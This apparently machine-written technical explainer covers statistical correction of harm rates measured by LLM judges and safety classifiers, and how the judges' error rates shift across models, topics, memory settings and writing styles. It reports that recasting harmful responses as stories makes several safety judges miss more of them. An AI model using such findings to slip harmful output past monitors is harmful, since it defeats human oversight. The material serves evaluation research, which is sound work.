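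Lee and colleagues reach the opposite preference because they consider calibration sets that aren't random samples. A developer may deliberately collect harmful examples, or label a set once and use it for years while the base rate changes. If the TPR and FPR stay the same, inversion is still right on average in large samples, but PPI gives

J × (true base rate) + (1 − J) × (base rate in the calibration set).

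PPI therefore pulls the estimate towards whatever share of harmful cases the calibration set happens to contain. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the true accuracy was 50% and the calibration set's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%. J was 0.6, so by this formula PPI would be wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

The table shows how the methods perform on the chatbot classifier, with 200 human labels and 10,000 outputs that only the judge has graded. The standard errors are in percentage points and assume a random calibration set. The last column shows the average estimate when the true rate is 1% but half the calibration set is harmful.

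| Method | Standard error, true rate 1% | Standard error, true rate 30% | Estimate of a 1% rate from a half-harmful calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.70 | 3.24 | 50% |
| Inversion | 1.84 | 2.11 | 1% |
| PPI | 1.57 | 1.86 | 8.4% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.66 | 1.77 | about 15% |

Inversion ignores how many of the labelled cases are harmful. Its estimate is therefore not biased when the developer chose that number, but it loses useful information when the labelled cases are a random sample. PPI++ makes the fullest use of that number, so it benefits most from a random sample, but without one it has the largest error of the methods that use the judge.

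*Causal Judge Evaluation* found the same trade-off in a separate test. Landesberg and Narayan compared inversion with a method that learns how the judge's numerical score relates to human labels. They used pairs of answers with a true rate of 51% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 30% to 70%. Inversion's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the score-based method was 14 points too low at one end of that range and 14 too high at the other. When the two rates matched, the score-based method's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for inversion.

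The two positions are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the base rate to future work, and Lee and colleagues accept that inversion can have a higher variance. If the labelled cases are a random sample of the outputs in question, PPI++ is better, and it needs no assumption about the judge's errors. If the developer chose the cases by class, or drew them from a population with a different base rate, inversion is better, provided that the TPR and FPR are the same in both populations. If those rates also differ, neither method is reliable.

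### Rare harms

Inversion has the greatest relative uncertainty when harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags 10 of 200 harmless outputs and 180 of 200 harmful ones in a calibration set, then flags 585 of 10,000 live outputs. The corrected rate is 1%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 0 to 4.0%, so the data are consistent with any harm rate from zero to four times the estimate.

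Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR on 200 harmless cases, which contributes 1.8 points. The limited number of judged outputs contributes 0.28 points, and the error in the TPR contributes less than 0.03. Reducing the FPR's contribution to 0.2 points would take about 16,000 labelled harmless outputs.

A higher threshold can reduce the standard error without requiring more harmless cases. With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.01, the same 200 harmless cases would give a standard error of about 1.0 points, even though J falls from 0.85 to 0.69.

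If the true rate of harm is 1% and the developer measures the judge's false positive rate on 200 harmless outputs, about 30% of calibration sets will contain enough false alarms to make the corrected rate negative. Replacing a negative rate with zero is sensible for a single result, but it biases an average upward, so the estimates from many calibration sets would average about 1.3%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows this practice in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews were similar in 65,704 pairs. On 94 pairs that people considered different, it had an FPR of 3.2%, so any group of pairs with a flagged rate below 3.2% got a corrected rate of zero. That FPR is based on only three false positives, so the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study's intervals allow for this uncertainty because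 each of 10,000 bootstrap repetitions drew new error rates as well as a new sample of papers.

Some developers need to know only whether the rate of harm is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into a flagged rate:

flagged-rate limit = FPR + J × harm limit.

For a harm limit of 2%, the chatbot classifier's flagged rate would have to be below 6.7%. The observed 5.85% is too close to that threshold to show that the limit is met. The FPR was measured on only 200 cases, so the 6.7% is uncertain by about 1.5 points, which is more than the 0.85-point gap.

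### When nothing is flagged

If the flagged rate is zero, inversion gives −FPR ÷ J, which can't be above zero when J is positive. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in *Catching One in Five*, a study of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality check failed none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, which no correction of the zero rate could have recovered.

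The language model judge behind the check had detected such problems. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them, and 114 of the notes described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The scoring system had no category for these faults, so 113 of the 114 went under "brand voice". The scores did not affect the final pass or fail, which depended only on crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules. A developer who sees no flags should therefore first check that the judge's verdicts are included in the reported result.

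A developer who has already measured a judge's TPR can set an upper limit on the rate of harm even when the judge flags nothing. If the judge flags none of 100 random outputs, it probably flags fewer than 3% of outputs overall. The rate of harm would then be below about 3.3% if the TPR is 0.90, or below 15% if it is 0.20. As the TPR approaches zero, there is no longer an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true rate cannot be inferred from a zero rate without independent human data, which is right for their system because its TPR may have been zero.

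Human annotators also miss defects. When two annotators independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found 15 defective and the other 9, with only 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. Inversion and PPI both treat human labels as the truth, so they would carry such mistakes into the corrected rate.

### Sampling live traffic with the judge's help

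A developer can also use the judge to decide which outputs people should read. Suppose that the chatbot produces a million live outputs, of which the judge flags 58,500. People label 100 random flagged outputs and 100 random unflagged ones. On average, 15.4% of the flagged sample and 0.1% of the unflagged sample are harmful. Weighting each figure by its group's share of traffic gives

0.0585 × 15.4% + 0.9415 × 0.1% = 1.0%.

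This calculation uses no TPR or FPR from an earlier test, so it doesn't assume label shift. The human labels come from the live outputs, and the developer knows each output's chance of being sampled. If the judge got worse, the estimate would still be right on average but less precise. With useful flags, 200 labels give a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, about half the 0.70 from a simple random sample of the same size. If the judge flagged 5% of outputs at random, the standard error would be 0.95.

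A sample of 100 unflagged outputs contains no harmful ones about nine times out of ten, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the judge misses nothing. A single harmful output in the sample adds almost a full percentage point to the estimate. A reliable interval therefore needs more labels, but fewer than the other methods require. A standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 700 labels with this design and about 2,500 with a simple random sample.

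Pinterest has run a more elaborate version daily for over a year. Dobi and colleagues start from the risk scores of the company's existing safety models and give each post a sampling weight of

(views)^ν × [(risk score)^γ + ε].

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours popular and risky posts. The small constant ε gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection, and posts without a score get a typical one, so new content isn't left out. If p is a post's probability of selection on each draw, the estimated share of views that go to violating posts is

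sum of (views × label ÷ p) ÷ sum of (views ÷ p),

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p cancels the favouritism, since a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much.

For three policies, adding risk scores to sampling by views made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high. Precision improves by a smaller factor, because any low-scoring violating post in the sample gets a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues monitor this by calculating an effective sample size, which falls when a few posts dominate the estimate. When they change the scoring model, they run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates agree.

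The design needs no label-shift assumption for the risk scores, but its labels come from a language model, which makes errors. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labelling model has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.1%, the system will report about 0.19% however many posts it samples. Dobi and colleagues give inversion as an optional correction, but in production they prefer to leave the reported figure uncorrected and track the labelling model's error rates, using expert-labelled test sets and human checks on a random subsample of each day's posts. Correcting the figure would require a very precise estimate of the FPR. Even if an FPR of 0.1% were measured on 10,000 harmless posts, the uncertainty in that measurement would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, about a third of the true rate.

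## Whether a judge's error rates carry over to new models and settings

Inversion saves labels only if a developer can measure a judge's TPR and FPR once and keep using them. Lee and colleagues' method allows this when the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is truly positive, and not on other factors such as which model wrote it. Researchers have compared the same judge across models, writing styles and topics, and found that its error rates often changed enough to make the correction inaccurate.

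### A confident answer with the wrong sign

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler tested a shared correction on 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, and the positive class was "correct".

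Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers. This mimics the situation of a developer who has labelled an old model's answers and wants to avoid labelling a new model's. The estimates below are bootstrap medians, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
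|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's TPR | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's FPR | 0.652 | 0.605 | |
| Judge's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Inversion with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Inversion with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with labels from each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

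Gemma was the more accurate model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge had rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers and only about 1% of Qwen's. By the earlier formula for changed error rates, this difference should make Gemma's estimate about

[0.766 × (0.746 − 0.988) + 0.234 × (0.652 − 0.605)] ÷ 0.382 = −0.46,

or 46 points too low. Dividing by a J of 0.382 turns an error of 17 points in the flagged rate into one of 46. The actual error was 52 points. Qwen's estimate was also 14 points too low, which hid part of the damage.

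Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true difference. The judge's low J may be partly due to the test's design, because a model can choose the right answer letter after incomplete reasoning, and the judge was given only the reasoning.

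Fiedler's simulations isolate the effect of a difference in J. The true gap between two models was 5 percentage points, and the judge's TPR equalled its specificity. Fiedler held J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Even with the difference fixed at 0.05, its intervals missed the true gap too often at moderate values of J. The PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time throughout, as expected, because the simulation gave PPI++ a random labelled sample from each model.

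### What a comparison of J can miss

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them, all with confidence intervals. A low J is a reason to distrust every corrected estimate. A shared correction isn't defensible if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and it may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges Fiedler tried. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

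Comparing J alone can also miss changes in TPR and FPR that offset each other. If the chatbot classifier's TPR rose from 0.90 to 0.92 and its FPR from 0.05 to 0.07, J would stay at 0.85, but the estimated base rate would rise by 0.02 ÷ 0.85, or 2.4 percentage points. Similarly, on Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large had an FPR of 0.363 on Gemma's answers and 0.204 on Qwen's, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. Its TPR was also slightly higher on Gemma's answers, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2. A developer should therefore compare the TPRs and FPRs separately, and pay most attention to the FPRs when positives are rare.

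A correct comparison between two models is also weak evidence that the judge is good. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave the two models accuracies of 72.3% and 69.8%, but the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. The verdicts happened to overstate both accuracies by about 39 points, so the raw difference of 2.5 points was close to the true difference of 2.6.

Checking the error rates requires labelling outputs from every model, which is much of the work a shared calibration set was meant to avoid. A developer needs about 4,200 labelled harmless outputs from each model for the difference between false positive rates of 5% and 6% to equal two standard errors.

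### Safety judges on different models and styles

The same problem appears in safety grading. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the same attack to give 520 harmful requests to each of two chatbots, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses and found 22 harmful ones from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to grade such responses, missed 5 of the 22 and 16 of the 26, so its TPR was 0.77 on Llama 2's responses and 0.38 on Llama 3's, a gap of about three standard errors. OpenAI's moderation tool had an FPR of 2.2% on Llama 2's responses and 6.9% on Llama 3's.

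In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of agent responses. One response in each pair was written with access to memories of earlier tasks and the other without. The judge's FPR was 4.5% without memory and 16.5% with it. The table shows what inversion would give if a developer measured the error rates without memory and reused them for responses written with it.

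| Judge and change of setting | Harmful, by human labels | Judge's raw rate | Inversion with the first setting's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 to Llama 3 | 4.2% to 5.0% | 4.4% to 1.9% | 4.2% to 0.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 2 to Llama 3 | 4.2% to 5.0% | 3.5% to 7.7% | 4.2% to 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, no memory to memory | 9.7% to 20.7% | 13.3% to 33.6% | 9.7% to 32.0% |

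In all three cases, correcting with shared error rates gives a worse comparison than using the raw rates. The corrected difference is always the raw difference divided by J, so the correction enlarges any part of the difference that came from the judge's errors. The Llama figures rest on only 48 harmful responses and one annotator's view of harm, but the two judges disagree about which chatbot is safer, and the human labels show hardly any difference between the chatbots.

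Judges can also err in opposite directions on the same outputs. Across both chatbots, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 harmful responses and raised 6 false alarms, whereas Llama Guard 3, another fine-tuned judge, missed 3 and raised 20. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this difference to different definitions of harm. Of the HarmBench classifier's 16 misses on Llama 3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. A developer therefore can't apply one judge's correction to another, even on identical outputs.

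A response's style alone can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, news or stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals, so the base rate stayed at 50%.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
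|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three judges flagged fewer responses when the responses were written as stories, and LLaMA Guard flagged more. If 10% of a chatbot's outputs were harmful and it began to write in this style, inversion with the original error rates would estimate the harmful share at −4.5% with the HarmBench classifier and 16.7% with LLaMA Guard. Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so the smaller changes may be due to chance, but the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18. Writing the responses as bullet points changed the error rates much less.

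Many studies report only how often a judge agrees with people, which isn't enough to detect such changes. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), the judge GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 agent runs. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised agreement. Agreement, like plain accuracy, can also be high for a judge that flags nothing. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found a similar problem in small language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of responses, these models flagged no attacks as successful, though larger judges and human annotators found many that were.

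### An audit of outputs that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the stronger claim that judges grade outputs produced under attack only slightly better than chance. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for outputs from four open-weight models and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. They measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases for every combination of model and attack. Three of the judges were 51%, 54% and 59% accurate. Accuracy also varied by model. For unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

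A better threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. If a higher score always means a higher chance of harm, J can't exceed 2 × AUROC − 1 at any threshold. J is therefore at most 0.28 on the attack with the highest AUROC, and on the attack with the lowest, the judge does no better than guessing.

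People labelled only the outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so these figures don't describe the judges' performance on all outputs. The researchers did this to reduce labelling, since most attempts produce refusals that everyone would grade correctly. They describe the labelled set as fairly balanced, but the paper reverses the percentages. The 1,437 harmful outputs are 22% of the set, not 78%, so more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

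An invented example shows how this selection lowers accuracy. Suppose that 10,000 outputs fall into three groups:

| Kind of output | Number | Flagged by the first judge | Flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Harmless but suspicious | 1,100 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Plain refusal | 8,600 | 0 | 0 |

If people label only the 1,400 outputs that the first judge flagged, the second judge's measured TPR is 60%, its FPR is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 55%. Over all 10,000 outputs, its FPR is 550 out of 9,700, or 5.7%, and its balanced accuracy is 77%. Labelling only flagged outputs lowers the measured AUROC in the same way. It could also inflate a judge's measured TPR, because the labelled set leaves out any harmful output that StrongREJECT missed, and other judges may miss the same ones.

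The audit therefore doesn't measure the judges' overall TPR and FPR, and its error rates can't be used in an inversion for unfiltered outputs. It does show that the four judges were poor at finding StrongREJECT's false alarms, so using one of them as a second opinion would have added little. Using all four wouldn't have fixed this, because for some requests they were almost unanimous and still wrong. On outputs that the other judges all got wrong, the accuracy of the same three judges fell to between 17% and 30%. Errors this closely related violate the independence assumption behind methods that estimate a base rate from several classifiers without labels.

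The researchers correct reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back the harms the judge missed. For the chatbot classifier in live traffic, 5.85% × 15.4% gives 0.9%, which is only slightly below the true 1% because the TPR is high. The error is much larger for the HarmBench classifier on Llama 3 in Wan and colleagues' data. All 10 of its flags were correct, so multiplying by precision leaves the reported rate at 1.9%, compared with 5.0% by human labels. A complete correction also divides by the TPR, which requires labels for outputs the judge did not flag.

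In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The judge was wrong about 1 of the responses it called unsafe and 13 of those it called safe. The paper concludes that its reported rates of harm are mild underestimates, but the size of the underestimate depends on how often the judge flags responses. If the judge flagged 10% of responses and these samples were representative, the true rate would be 0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 13%, or about 22%.

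### Scores that depend on the model

Methods that use scores, such as EM, also need the judge's calibration to carry over. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, tested nine guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs, on 12 benchmarks. Most were overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100% but were wrong far more often than that implies.

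The calibration error also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. WildGuard's was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala, an older chatbot. Some of this variation could be label shift, since the share of harmful responses probably differed between chatbots, but Liu and colleagues didn't separate label shift from other causes.

Recalibration on one dataset carried over only partly to others. Temperature scaling fitted on a small benchmark lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine guard models, usually by a few percentage points or less, but raised it for MD-Judge from 11.4% to 14.5%. Batch calibration, which needs no labels, divides each class's probability by its average over the test set. On one benchmark it raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that unequal class sizes cause such failures, because an average score reflects the base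 rate as well as the model's bias.

### Which changes are label shift

A developer can often tell from the nature of a change whether the old error rates are likely to hold.

| Change | Label shift? |
|---|---|
| More users send the same kinds of harmful request | Yes, if the chatbot responds as before |
| Harmful outputs move from one topic to another | No, though error rates may hold within each topic |
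| A new model or a new writing style | No, unless the judge treats its outputs of each class as it did before |
| A safety update replaces harmful answers with refusals | Not exactly, because harmless outputs now include more refusals |
| The developer changes the definition of harm | No |
| The developer changes the judge, its prompt or its threshold | No, because the error rates belong to the old judge |

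A judge can be much better at some topics than at others, so its overall error rates depend on the mix of topics. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which graded outputs from recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a chatbot's harmful outputs moved from an even mix of the two to biology alone, the TPR would fall from 0.78 to 0.67, even though the judge was no worse at either topic. Measuring error rates by topic would solve this problem, as long as people labelled enough cases in each.

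A judge's false positive rate can rise when a model refuses more often. Of the 34 false alarms that OpenAI's moderation tool raised on Llama 3's responses, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. With such a judge, a safety update that replaces harmful answers with refusals could turn true positives into false alarms and leave the flagged rate almost unchanged.

A new definition of harm changes the true labels, but the judge may keep applying the old definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their existing definition. Suppose the chatbot's developer adopts a stricter policy under which another 2% of outputs count as harmful, and the judge flags only 5% of these. The true rate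 is now 3% and the TPR has fallen from 0.90 to 0.33. The flagged rate is still 5.85%, so inverting it with the old error rates still gives an estimate of 1%.

Recalibrating after a change of judge takes less work than after a change of definition, because the human labels remain valid. The developer can run the new judge on the same calibration set and measure its error rates without new labelling.

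### Working with error rates that may have changed

The safest approach is to calibrate separately for each model and setting, using PPI++ if the labels come from a random sample. Fiedler also prefers this method when J is reasonably high.

A developer who has too few labels for that can still check the FPR with a small number of labels when harm is rare, because most flags are then false alarms. In the earlier example, the chatbot classifier's FPR rose from 0.05 to 0.06, and inversion estimated a true rate of 1% as 2.2%. With a flagged rate of 6.84%, that estimate implies that 28% of flagged outputs are harmful. If people label 100 random flagged outputs, they should find about 13 harmful ones, which is more than three standard errors below the 28 implied by the estimate. Multiplying the flagged rate by the share of false alarms, 6.84% × 87%, gives a new FPR of about 6%, with a standard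 error of 0.2 percentage points. This check can't detect a fall in the TPR, because that requires labels for outputs that the judge passed.

*Constrained likelihood* helps when a developer has only a few labels from the new model. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen and colleagues limit the judge's TPR and FPR to 75% credible intervals computed from human labels. On a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, this cut mean squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence cut it by over 30% when labels were scarce.

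In these tests, the human labels and the judge's verdicts were for outputs from the same model, so the results don't show that limits measured on one model are valid for another. Shen and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that more data can't remove. At a failure rate of 1%, a small mistake in the false positive rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the true positive rate. Grading more outputs with limits measured on another model could therefore make a wrong estimate look more precise.

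Some studies have to assume, without testing, that the judge's error rates carry over, but they can disclose this, as the 2026 study of AI reviewers for scientific papers does. Its intervals account for the small size of its labelled set but not for the possibility that the judge makes different errors on other pairs of review comments. For example, if two AI reviewers tend to phrase unrelated criticisms alike, the judge's FPR could be higher for their reviews, and the correction would overestimate the overlap.

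Reporting a range makes such an assumption visible in the result. Suppose a judge's FPR has been between 2% and 5% on earlier models and its TPR between 0.65 and 0.90, and it flags 10% of a new model's outputs. The rate of harm is then between 5.9% and 12.7%, using the limits given earlier for uncertain error rates. If the judge flags 4%, the range is 0 to 3.2%. Sampling error would widen both ranges. The judge's error rates on the new model may also fall outside the ranges seen on earlier models, so the developer still needs to label some of the new model's outputs.
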